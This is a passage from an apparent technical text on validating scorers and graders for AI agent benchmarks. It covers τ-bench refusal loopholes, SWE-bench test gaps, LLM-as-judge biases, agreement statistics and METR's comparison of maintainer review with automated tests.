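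When a customer asks for something that the rules forbid, a good agent looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that says nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so the scorer passes it too. Zhu and colleagues found that such requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than a silent agent would score from these requests alone.

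Some later models also scored below the silent agent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 14 evaluations on 50 airline tasks, all with the same general-purpose harness. At least seven scores were below the silent agent's 38%, including 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. A buyer who looked only at the scores would have preferred the silent agent to these agents, even though they could do things it can't, such as booking a flight.

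Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released a revised version in March 2026. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes corrected reference actions, fewer ambiguities and tighter criteria in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but doesn't mention the do-nothing agent. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work.

The corrections in *SABER* change which tasks a silent agent passes. At least three airline tasks had an empty list of reference actions, and the researchers added a real action to each, such as cancelling a booking, so a silent agent now fails them. In the task with the $150 certificate, they removed the certificate and left only look-ups. Look-ups don't change the database, so a silent agent now passes this task, which it used to fail.

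The underlying rule seems unchanged. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which copies the τ²-bench airline scoring exactly, requires the final database to be correct and the agent to communicate any required facts. The score doesn't include whether the agent followed the airline's policy. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution doesn't change the database. On 23 of them, the scorer didn't require the agent to communicate any facts either, so the silent agent received full marks.

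The copy they tested probably already contained Sierra's corrections, because it included banking tasks that Sierra released at the same time. If the airline part still has 50 tasks, as in *AppSci-Bench*, a silent agent now passes 46% of them, and the loophole is larger than in 2025.

A scorer can close this gap by requiring evidence that the agent refused. In the telecom tasks, according to Inspect Evals, the agent must also make certain tool calls. A silent agent therefore fails any task with at least one required call. This rule would still pass an agent that looks up the right booking and then says nothing, so a better rule would have the agent record its decision and the reason in a separate field. Until the maintainers make such a change, anyone who publishes an airline score should also report the score of an agent that does nothing.

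### Plausible wrong solutions must fail

A scorer can reject an agent that does nothing and still pass one that cancels the wrong flight. The author therefore also needs to test the scorer on near-misses, which are attempts that are wrong in one small respect.

Zhang and colleagues generated near-misses for τ²-bench by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. The scorer handled every test attempt correctly on 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected the silent agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On those 33 tasks, it rejected an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task.

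They damaged correct results in a similar way on Terminal-Bench, for example by increasing a number by 10% or cutting off the end of a file. They also cut some of the reference scripts short. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 such attempts. Not all 44 are necessarily false passes, since some changes may not have affected anything the task required. Automatically generated near-misses generally have this weakness, so somebody has to check whether each one is wrong.

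The test attempts can have gaps. To look for them, Zhang and colleagues deleted one check from the scorer at a time and reran the attempts. If no verdict changes, no test attempt depends on that check. In the invoice task, if the author deleted the comparison of stored invoices, the repair that also changes a stored invoice would pass, so the test attempts cover that check. But deleting the comparison of prices would change no verdict, so the author should add an attempt that alters a price.

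Other recent work also automates parts of this testing. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for scorers of web agents, contains ordinary endings, permitted alternatives and several types of failure. It links each false pass to the condition that the attempt violated, so the scorer's author can see which check is missing. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) has a model search for valid inputs that separate correct programs from wrong ones. In one example, a generated input exposed an error in a program that had passed the benchmark's whole test set.

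### Adding tests to SWE-bench

Damaged reference solutions may be easier to judge than the mistakes agents really make. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for real mistakes among agents' repairs that had already passed on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite (another selection, with 300 tasks).

In their method, GPT-4o, a language model, first reads the bug report, the existing tests and an outline of the project's files. It chooses the three files where new tests are most likely to belong, narrows these to particular functions and lines, and writes the tests. The researchers generated many versions at different randomness settings to get more varied tests.

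The researchers then ran the new tests on two copies of the program, one with the developers' official repair and one with the agent's. If the results differed, two of them examined the case and decided together whether the original tests had been inadequate. Model fees averaged $1.60 per task, and running the tests took 300 hours.

The researchers also found a fault in the code that reads the test results. The code searches a log for test names, but when a log entry runs over two lines, it could mistake a description, such as "Regression for #9362", for a test name. This fault put errors in the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both sets.

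| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passed repairs on those tasks that the new tests showed to be wrong | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Wrong repairs found by correcting the log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong repairs found by both methods together | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard ranks that changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Many agents changed rank even though their scores changed little. No agent on the Lite leaderboard lost more than 2.7 percentage points, but the scores were close enough for small losses to change the order. On Verified, an Amazon agent had been first with 55.0% and an agent called devlo second with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven repairs and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. These leaderboards date from December 2024.

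The 26 inadequate test sets that *UTBoost* found in SWE-bench Verified had got past a review by 93 professional developers. Yu and colleagues may have missed others, since their method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, which were about 75% of Lite and 82% of Verified. They also examined only repairs that had passed, so they did not estimate how many correct repairs the tests reject.

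### The same attempt must get the same verdict

Scoring the same attempt repeatedly detects tests that depend on timing or chance, as well as model graders that give inconsistent verdicts. *GameEngineBench* scored all 1,210 of its attempts a second time and got the same verdict every time. Zhang and colleagues scored their test attempts on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, and verdicts changed on two tasks.

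A few repetitions can easily miss an occasional error. If a test wrongly fails a correct repair one time in ten, three runs will all give the same verdict about 73% of the time, so the author will probably notice nothing. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both verdicts. That many runs take little time for a short program but a lot for a large test suite, where the author might concentrate on tests that involve time limits or network connections. Some of the runs should be on a busy computer, because a test that depends on speed may be stable on an idle one.

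Rerunning a scorer can't reveal an error it makes every time. On refusal tasks, for example, τ-bench's database comparison always passes a silent agent, even though *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the comparison as rigorous and free of subjectivity.

### How scorer errors change the published rate

Even a well-tested scorer will make some errors. Their effect on the average score depends on the true success rate p, the share s of good attempts that the scorer passes, and the share f of bad attempts that it passes. A perfect scorer has s = 1 and f = 0.

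Good attempts make up a share p of the total, and the scorer passes a share s of them. Bad attempts make up 1 − p, and the scorer passes a share f of them. Adding the two kinds of passes gives the expected observed rate:

- Observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose a scorer passes 90% of true successes (s = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1). A model that truly succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks gets 36 correct passes and 6 false ones, so its reported rate is 42%. A model that succeeds on 80 gets 72 correct passes and 2 false ones, for a reported rate of 74%. The scorer has raised the weaker model's score and lowered the stronger one's, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 32.

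Rearranging the formula explains why:

- Observed rate = f + p·(s − f)

The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.8 here. A model that always fails scores 10%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The errors cancel out when the true success rate is 50%. As models improve, false fails affect the score more and false passes affect it less, because there are more good attempts to reject and fewer bad ones to accept.

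Real benchmarks have had ceilings of this kind. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that mistakes in τ-bench limited agents' scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and about 92% on the retail tasks.

An f of 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the built-in scorers of web-agent benchmarks with a more elaborate scorer. The built-in scorers consistently passed more than 20% of the attempts that the elaborate scorer marked as failures. The comparison treats the elaborate scorer as correct, so some of the disagreements may be that scorer's errors.

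### Correcting the observed rate

If s and f are known, solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

- Estimated true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

An observed pass rate of 42% becomes (0.42 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.4, which is the true rate in the example. The calculation requires s to be larger than f. If they are equal, the scorer passes good and bad attempts equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about success.

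The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. Suppose an evaluator collects 50 bad attempts and the scorer passes 5 of them. The best estimate of f is 10%, but with so few attempts the true value could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. Even if s is exactly 0.9, an observed rate of 42% could then correspond to a true rate between about 30% and 44%. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the observed rate, by a factor of 1.25 when s − f is 0.8. A corrected rate above 100% or below zero means that the estimates are wrong or that chance has had a large effect.

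To estimate f, the evaluator needs to sample bad attempts and count how many pass. Many audits instead sample passes and count how many are bad, as *UTBoost* did. That share doesn't measure f, because it also depends on the model's success rate. In the example with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 6 of the weaker model's 42 passes are false (14%), but only 2 of the stronger model's 74 are (3%), even though the scorer passes 10% of bad attempts from both models.

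The most serious problem is that s, the share of good attempts the scorer passes, and f, the share of bad attempts it passes, can differ between models. Suppose two models both succeed on 60% of tasks, and the scorer passes 90% of good attempts from either. But it passes 5% of the first model's bad attempts and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second model's mistakes look more plausible. The observed success rates are then 56% and 62%. If the evaluator corrects both using the average f of 12.5%, the results are about 56% and 64%, so the correction widens the false gap from 6 percentage points to about 8.

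The refusal tasks in τ-bench show how such differences arise. The scorer always passes an agent that fails by doing nothing, but it always fails one that grants the forbidden request, because doing so changes the database. The value of f therefore depends on how a model tends to fail, so the same value can't be used for both a cautious agent and an overeager one.

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original airline tasks and on their corrected version. The results suggest that errors in a benchmark can affect models very differently.

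| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. A formula that uses the same s and f for all three models could not have predicted this, because it would have preserved their order. The corrected version also has clearer instructions, and the models made new attempts at it, so the scoring may not explain the whole change.

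An evaluator who uses the correction should therefore estimate s and f separately for each model, from a random sample of its real attempts that people have checked carefully. The corrected figure should come with a range that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. If the sample reveals a fault in the scorer that the evaluator can fix, fixing it and rescoring all the stored attempts is better than correcting the figure, because it corrects the individual verdicts as well as the average.

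## Using models and people as graders

Three of the four checks in the repaired invoice rule are programs. The fourth is whether the text in cause.txt identifies the cause of the error, and nobody can list in advance every correct way to say that. Summaries, replies to customers and research reports are hard to check for the same reason. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives program documentation as another example, because it is mostly free text and hard to test automatically.

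A program is the better scorer wherever it can do the job, since it costs little to run and usually returns the same result every time. Evaluators can often split a task, as in the invoice example, so that the grader judges only what programs can't. People could do that grading, but ten models with five attempts at each of 500 tasks produce 25,000 attempts, which would take a person 1,250 hours at three minutes each. Evaluators therefore often have a language model do all of this grading and people check a sample.

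### How a model grader works

The evaluation software sends the grader a prompt with several parts. They usually include the task's instructions, the answer, a reference answer or rubric, and directions for writing the verdict. For the invoice task, the directions could read:

> Below is the content of cause.txt. A correct explanation identifies the cause as rounding individual lines before adding them. Any wording will do, but a list of possible causes fails. Explain your judgement in two or three sentences, then end with a line containing only "VERDICT: PASS" or "VERDICT: FAIL".

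The reference saves the grader from finding the bug itself. Without a reference, the grader has to solve the task before it can judge the answer, and it may make the same mistake as the model under test. A grader with a reference can still be wrong, as WebArena's was when it marked an incorrect travel time to Boston's airport as correct.

The evaluator also decides how much of the attempt the grader sees. For the invoice explanation, the text of cause.txt is enough. If the grader also saw the agent's closing message, a claim that everything now works could sway the score. But if a rubric covers whether the agent checked its work, the grader needs the part of the transcript that shows the check, because without it the score would be a guess.

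In the example, the grader writes its explanation before its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends this order because a detailed rationale makes the grader rely less on superficial cues. The explanation also gives a human reviewer something to check.

A program then reads the verdict from the last line. The evaluator also needs a rule for replies with no readable verdict. If the grader gives points, the program can use the probabilities of the possible scores as well as the score in the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a grader might give 40% to a score of 4, 35% to a 3 and 25% to a 2. The most likely score is then 4, but the average is 3.15. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average consistently worked better than the most likely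 score. The method needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

When a rubric has several items, errors are usually easier to find if the grader answers a yes-or-no question for each item, and a program adds up the points, instead of the grader giving one overall mark. The questions should be narrow. "Does the report state how many invoices were wrong?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the report complete?"

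Even small grading error rates matter when an attempt has to satisfy every item. If a grader correctly recognises each satisfied item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect report passes a ten-item rubric only about 60% of the time. Having programs check as many items as possible, as OSWorld 2.0 does, helps.

### Order, length, family and tone

When a grader chooses the better of two answers, it may favour one because of its position. The textbook puts this effect at up to 10 to 15 percentage points and recommends judging every pair in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and may make little difference for some recent graders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders and measured an average position bias of 0.020 for three Claude models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested graders that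 also process images and found that sensitivity to order varied widely between models. Judging each answer separately against a rubric avoids position bias.

The evidence on length is less consistent. On MT-Bench, a test made of chat conversations, *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 graders and below 0.005 for 17 of them. But *MM-JudgeBias* compared answers with longer versions that meant the same thing and found that graders were even more sensitive to length than to order. The two studies used different material, so a low length bias in chat doesn't show that a grader will ignore padding elsewhere.

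A grader's preference for a longer answer can be correct, because the longer answer may contain more of what the task requires. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguished useful length from filler with two kinds of answer pair. In one, the longer answer contained filler. In the other, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so the longer one was more complete. All five graders usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. They differed on filler, which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised and other models rewarded. An evaluator can easily make such pairs from a few dozen real answers.

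Graders may also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. *MM-JudgeBias* had models score their own answers and those of others, and they tended to give their own higher marks. *Judging the Judges* found that, on 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude, graders didn't consistently prefer answers from their own family. A higher mark for a grader's own answer doesn't prove bias, since the answer may be better. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the grader's marks with marks given by people.

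The effect may partly depend on what the grader knows about an answer's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that graders are biased when a label names the author. Evaluators should therefore remove model names from everything the grader reads. They can also use a grader from a model family that isn't being compared. If every major family is being compared, they can repeat the grading with models from two or three families and see whether the ranking changes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings based only on model graders were robust in many datasets but not all.

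An answer's tone can also sway a grader. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident, authoritative answers, even wrong ones, among the known biases. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reported the largest measured weakness of this general kind. Its researchers had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge the feedback. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the graders identified more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

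A grader that passes most incorrect answers hides most of the difference in accuracy between models. If it passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones, a true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to about 6.

A stronger model may not be a better grader. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* found that a model's rating on a public ranking didn't predict how well it caught wrong answers. It also found that a statistical correction based on human-labelled feedback helped more than having several graders vote, even with very little labelled data.

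In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that graders' scores for the same text varied between runs, and in the worst case were almost arbitrary. A majority vote over several runs reduces this variation, but it can't remove an error that the grader makes every time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can also change when the evaluator replaces the grader and keeps the same answers. The grader's exact model version therefore has to stay fixed throughout a comparison.

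### Checking a grader against people

These published measurements can help an evaluator choose a grader, but they can't show how well it will work on a new task. To find that out, people have to label a sample of real answers from the evaluation. They should use the same rubric and material as the grader, without seeing its verdicts. The evaluator needs separate samples for adjusting the grader's prompt and for the final measurement, because repeatedly adjusting the prompt to fit one set of labels makes the agreement on that set too high.

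Suppose a person and a model grader each judge the same 200 answers.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The grader and the person agree on 150 passes and 20 fails, which is 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. But the grader passed 20 of the 40 answers the person failed, so it missed half of the wrong answers.

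Agreement is high here mainly because most of the answers are good. A useless grader that passes every answer would agree with the person on all 160 good ones, for an agreement rate of 80%, only 5 percentage points lower. If 95% of the answers were good, it would reach 95%.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

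Chance agreement is how often the grader and the person would agree if they kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. The grader passes 85% of answers and the person 80%, so they would both pass 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% and both fail 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, for a chance agreement of 71%. Their observed agreement is also 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a grader that passes everything.

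A weakness of kappa is that it also depends on how many answers are good. In the next table, only the mix of good and bad answers changes. The grader has the same error rates as in the example, passing about 94% of the answers that the person passes and 50% of those the person fails.

| Share of answers that the person passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.48 |
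| 95% | 92% | 0.33 |

From the second row to the third, agreement rises and kappa falls, although the grader is no better or worse. It is therefore best to publish the whole two-by-two table, or at least both error rates. An evaluator also needs these rates to correct a published score.

The number of wrong answers in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If the grader passes half of only 40 wrong answers, the true share it wrongly passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If one answer in five is wrong, an evaluator who wants 200 wrong answers has to label about 1,000.

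Kappa is still useful for comparing graders on the same answers. *Reliability without Validity* used it to compare models on JudgeBench, a set of hard grading problems. Kappa was 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.653 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 0.309 (GPT-4o) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4) for three OpenAI models. These are large differences between models that an evaluator might treat as interchangeable.

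People make mistakes too, so at least two should label the sample independently. If two careful reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a grader's kappa of 0.48 may be due to a vague rubric rather than a bad grader.

### Microsoft's tests of its own graders

PyRIT is Microsoft's software for red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Its scorer decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) recounts that PyRIT at first searched for fixed text, such as "Sorry" as a sign that the model had refused. Model graders could handle more complicated cases, but they sometimes flagged harmless answers that sounded dangerous. They also missed harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording.

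To measure how often this happened, members of Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and responses. Some of the labels are true or false, depending on whether the response achieved the attacker's objective. Others are harm ratings from 1 to 5, which PyRIT converts to numbers between 0 and 1. Users can test any grader, including their own, against these labels.

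PyRIT identifies a grader by its whole configuration. The model, prompt, rubric and temperature (which controls how random the output is) can all affect the verdicts, so PyRIT computes a short code from them and stores the configuration's results under that code. Changing the rubric changes the code, so the old accuracy figures aren't attributed to the new grader. PyRIT repeats a measurement if the labelled data or the definition of a harm has changed, or if the user asks for more trials than it has stored.

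When PyRIT prints the results of an attack, it also prints the stored measurements for the grader that scored it. Few benchmarks do this, but it is worth copying because a reader who sees a success rate of 30% can also see how often the grader is wrong.

The choice of measure still matters. For true-or-false labels, PyRIT reports accuracy, which is the same as simple agreement, and F1, which combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of good answers that it passes. In the example with 200 answers, these shares are 88% and 94%, and F1 is 0.91, even though the grader passes half of the wrong answers. F1 does not count the answers that both the person and the grader fail, so when most answers pass, it is a poor measure of how well the grader identifies wrong ones. Calculated for fails instead of passes, F1 is only 0.57.

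Wrongly scoring an attack as successful also does more damage in PyRIT than in an ordinary test, because a verdict of "true" immediately ends an attack that runs over several turns. Correcting the score later can't show whether the attack would have succeeded if it had continued.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Kappa and F1 both assume that each answer has one correct verdict. Suppose a model explains the invoice bug as "the program rounds too early". One reviewer passes the answer because it identifies premature rounding, while another fails it because it doesn't mention the individual lines. Both read the rubric carefully, and neither made a mistake.

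The evaluator can settle this case by adding a sentence to the rubric. For qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity, a more precise rule may only hide a real difference of opinion. Evaluators usually make every rater choose one rating and then treat the majority's choice as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead evaluators to choose the wrong grader. They call it "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could reasonably consider several ratings correct.

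In a hypothetical example, ten people rate whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Four consider only "not toxic" acceptable. The other six find either rating reasonable but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. The majority label is then "not toxic", by ten votes to none. If the raters could instead give every rating they find acceptable, six of the ten would include "toxic".

Suppose a website wants to hold back any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic, which includes this one. The majority label is "not toxic", so a grader that rates the comment "toxic" is counted as wrong even though its rating leads to the right decision.

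Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters for a "response set" containing every rating they consider reasonable. An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains why a single choice can't replace this set. The ten votes for "not toxic" look the same whether six raters had doubts or none did. Even if raters make no careless errors, nobody can recover the response sets from the votes unless the options cover every combination of ratings. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable.

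The final paper covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The researchers chose the best grader for each task both in the usual way and with response sets, then compared their performance. In the worst case, the grader chosen in the usual way performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

A case study in the earlier version compared five models as graders of toxic comments and shows how the choice of grader changes. The existing labels contained only single choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. They then calculated how often each grader would make the same decision as people about holding back a comment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader if the share was between zero and 20%. At 30%, Mistral Small was the best and matched people's decisions 84% of the time, compared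 with 55% for Claude. Claude ranked first in every case under the usual comparison with majority labels.

Using response sets alone didn't guarantee a good choice of grader. When the assumed share was zero, comparing average errors on the response sets led to choosing Mistral Small, which matched people's decisions only 6% of the time, while Claude matched 61%. The measure scored graders on how close they came to the share of people who would accept a rating, but the decision depended only on whether that share was above or below half. Evaluators should therefore compare graders on the decision they want to make.

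Collecting response sets for a whole benchmark would be expensive, but a sample can show how much indeterminacy there is. Several people should rate each sampled item, because in the researchers' simulations, decisions based on one person's rating differed from decisions based on the whole population's ratings for 30% of items. One rating per item with a complete set of answer options was about as useful as three ratings without a complete set.

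### Automatic tests and human review of the same code

Human judgement can also show what a programmed check leaves out. METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code.

The 2025 comparison used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

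The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the proposed changes and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. The table shows the share of changes with each problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
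| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Leaving aside problems with the main function, code that passed the tests had about as many problems as code that failed them. This is weak evidence because only four changes passed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four acceptable, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

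That comparison used reviewers who weren't developers of the two projects, and it didn't measure how strict they were. METR (2026) fixed both problems in a larger study. It recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, although they could sometimes have guessed.

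The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the results for the maintainers' strictness. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, half the human rate, the model's adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted gap varied greatly by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

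The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A small check supports this. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid change, but METR hadn't chosen these changes at random.

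The type of review can change the order of the models. METR calculated a time horizon from each set of verdicts:

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but lower with the maintainers, who found its code quality clearly worse than that of the Claude models. The time estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length. The study also found signs that scores from the maintainers were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

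Defenders of the tests can reply that the maintainers applied standards that the task didn't state. The agent gets a description of a bug to fix, but isn't told that the project prefers short functions or a certain naming style. Scoring the agent on these preferences would be the same mistake as checking for a file that the instructions never mention. OpenAI makes the related point that developers wrote the original problem descriptions in such benchmarks for people who could discuss them at length, so the descriptions, the accepted code and the tests don't always match.

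METR accepts much of this. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it removed leftover debugging files so that agents wouldn't lose credit for them. It also notes that human developers can normally revise their work after a review, while the agents had one try. It doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

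The reply explains only part of the gap, however. The maintainers also rejected changes because they didn't fix the reported problem or because they broke other parts of the program. The tests had missed these failures, which count as failures even by the task's own standard. Some of the unstated standards weren't really hidden either, since a developer who joins a project is normally expected to learn its style from the existing code.

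An evaluator can ask reviewers separately whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything and whether the project would accept it. The first answer can reveal errors in the tests, and the second is closer to what a company wants to know before it relies on an agent's code. METR or others could find out how much of the gap comes from unstated standards by repeating the study with agents that receive the project's style rules and get one chance to revise their work after a review.

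## Ambiguous answers and attempts without a verdict

Human and model graders often receive attempts that don't clearly pass or fail, and some attempts stop before there is anything to grade. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts with one model and gets these results.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 52 |
| Wrong answer | 30 |
| Answer in the wrong format | 6 |
| Refusal | 4 |
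| Infrastructure failure, such as a dead container | 5 |
| Unreadable verdict from the model grader | 3 |

If only clear answers count, the score is 52 out of 82, or 63.4%. If malformed answers and refusals count as failures, it is 52 out of 92, or 56.5%. If everything except a correct answer counts as a failure, it is 52 out of 100, or 52%. The same answers can therefore produce scores more than 11 percentage points apart.

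To choose between these figures, the evaluator needs to know where the ambiguity comes from. The question may have several defensible readings, the model's answer may be unclear, or the measurement may have failed.

### Questions with several defensible readings

Suppose a model has to work out how many of the shop's invoices were wrong, and the shop has since cancelled one of the wrong ones. The count is 61 with the cancelled invoice and 60 without it. If the reference answer is 60, a model that answers 61 fails even though its reading of the question is reasonable.

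The quickest remedy is to accept both answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* when they cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks. For a question about which Mexican and American actress a French voice artist dubs, the only accepted answer was "Salma Hayek Pinault", so they added "Salma Hayek". This works when people can list all the defensible answers, but a model can easily match a long list by luck. The researchers removed questions that were too open-ended.

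The evaluator can also rewrite the question, for example by stating that cancelled invoices don't count. This keeps the subject in the benchmark, but the models have to answer again because they answered a different question before. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from the airline part of RuleArena, a benchmark of decisions based on written rules. The task left open how to allocate a passenger's baggage. An instruction to choose the cheapest allocation would resolve the ambiguity, but it would also create a new task. If the question was clear and only the reference answer was wrong, the evaluator can rescore the old answers.

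Rewriting a question can introduce new flaws. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a tool that looks for writing flaws in multiple-choice questions. Its developers had three language models revise questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), the share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the tool found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. These shares are rough because the tool makes mistakes, but they are still a good reason to have a person check every rewritten question.

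Some questions cannot be fixed. Vendrow and colleagues removed a school mathematics problem that mentions ten cow stalls and later twenty, and another about a curve whose equations were missing. To find such problems, they gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. If the question was sound but the reference answer was wrong, they corrected the answer.

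Faulty questions and reference answers caused about 75% of the models' recorded errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and more than half of the errors on most of the 15 benchmarks. Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real mistakes that people could easily have dismissed as noise. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and asks what "got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, wrongly chose the pen.

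This method misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to choose the same reading as the reference, so the researchers describe their error counts as a lower bound. The method also finds false fails more easily than false passes, which tends to raise scores.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses statistical methods to select suspicious questions for experts to review. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the selected questions had evident flaws. Even in the best case, about one in six did not, so the statistics alone are not enough reason to remove a question.

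Removing tasks from a benchmark can change the results considerably. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored about 13 percentage points higher on average on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, without the tasks an audit had flagged. This doesn't prove that those tasks were faulty, because removing difficult but sound tasks also raises scores.

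*BenchMarker* removed questions with writing errors from 12 benchmarks and, for comparison, separately removed the same number of questions at random. Removing the flawed questions moved models by up to two ranks, more than random removal did. The remaining questions may still differ from the original set in subject or difficulty, so an evaluator who removes questions should also publish the score on the full set.

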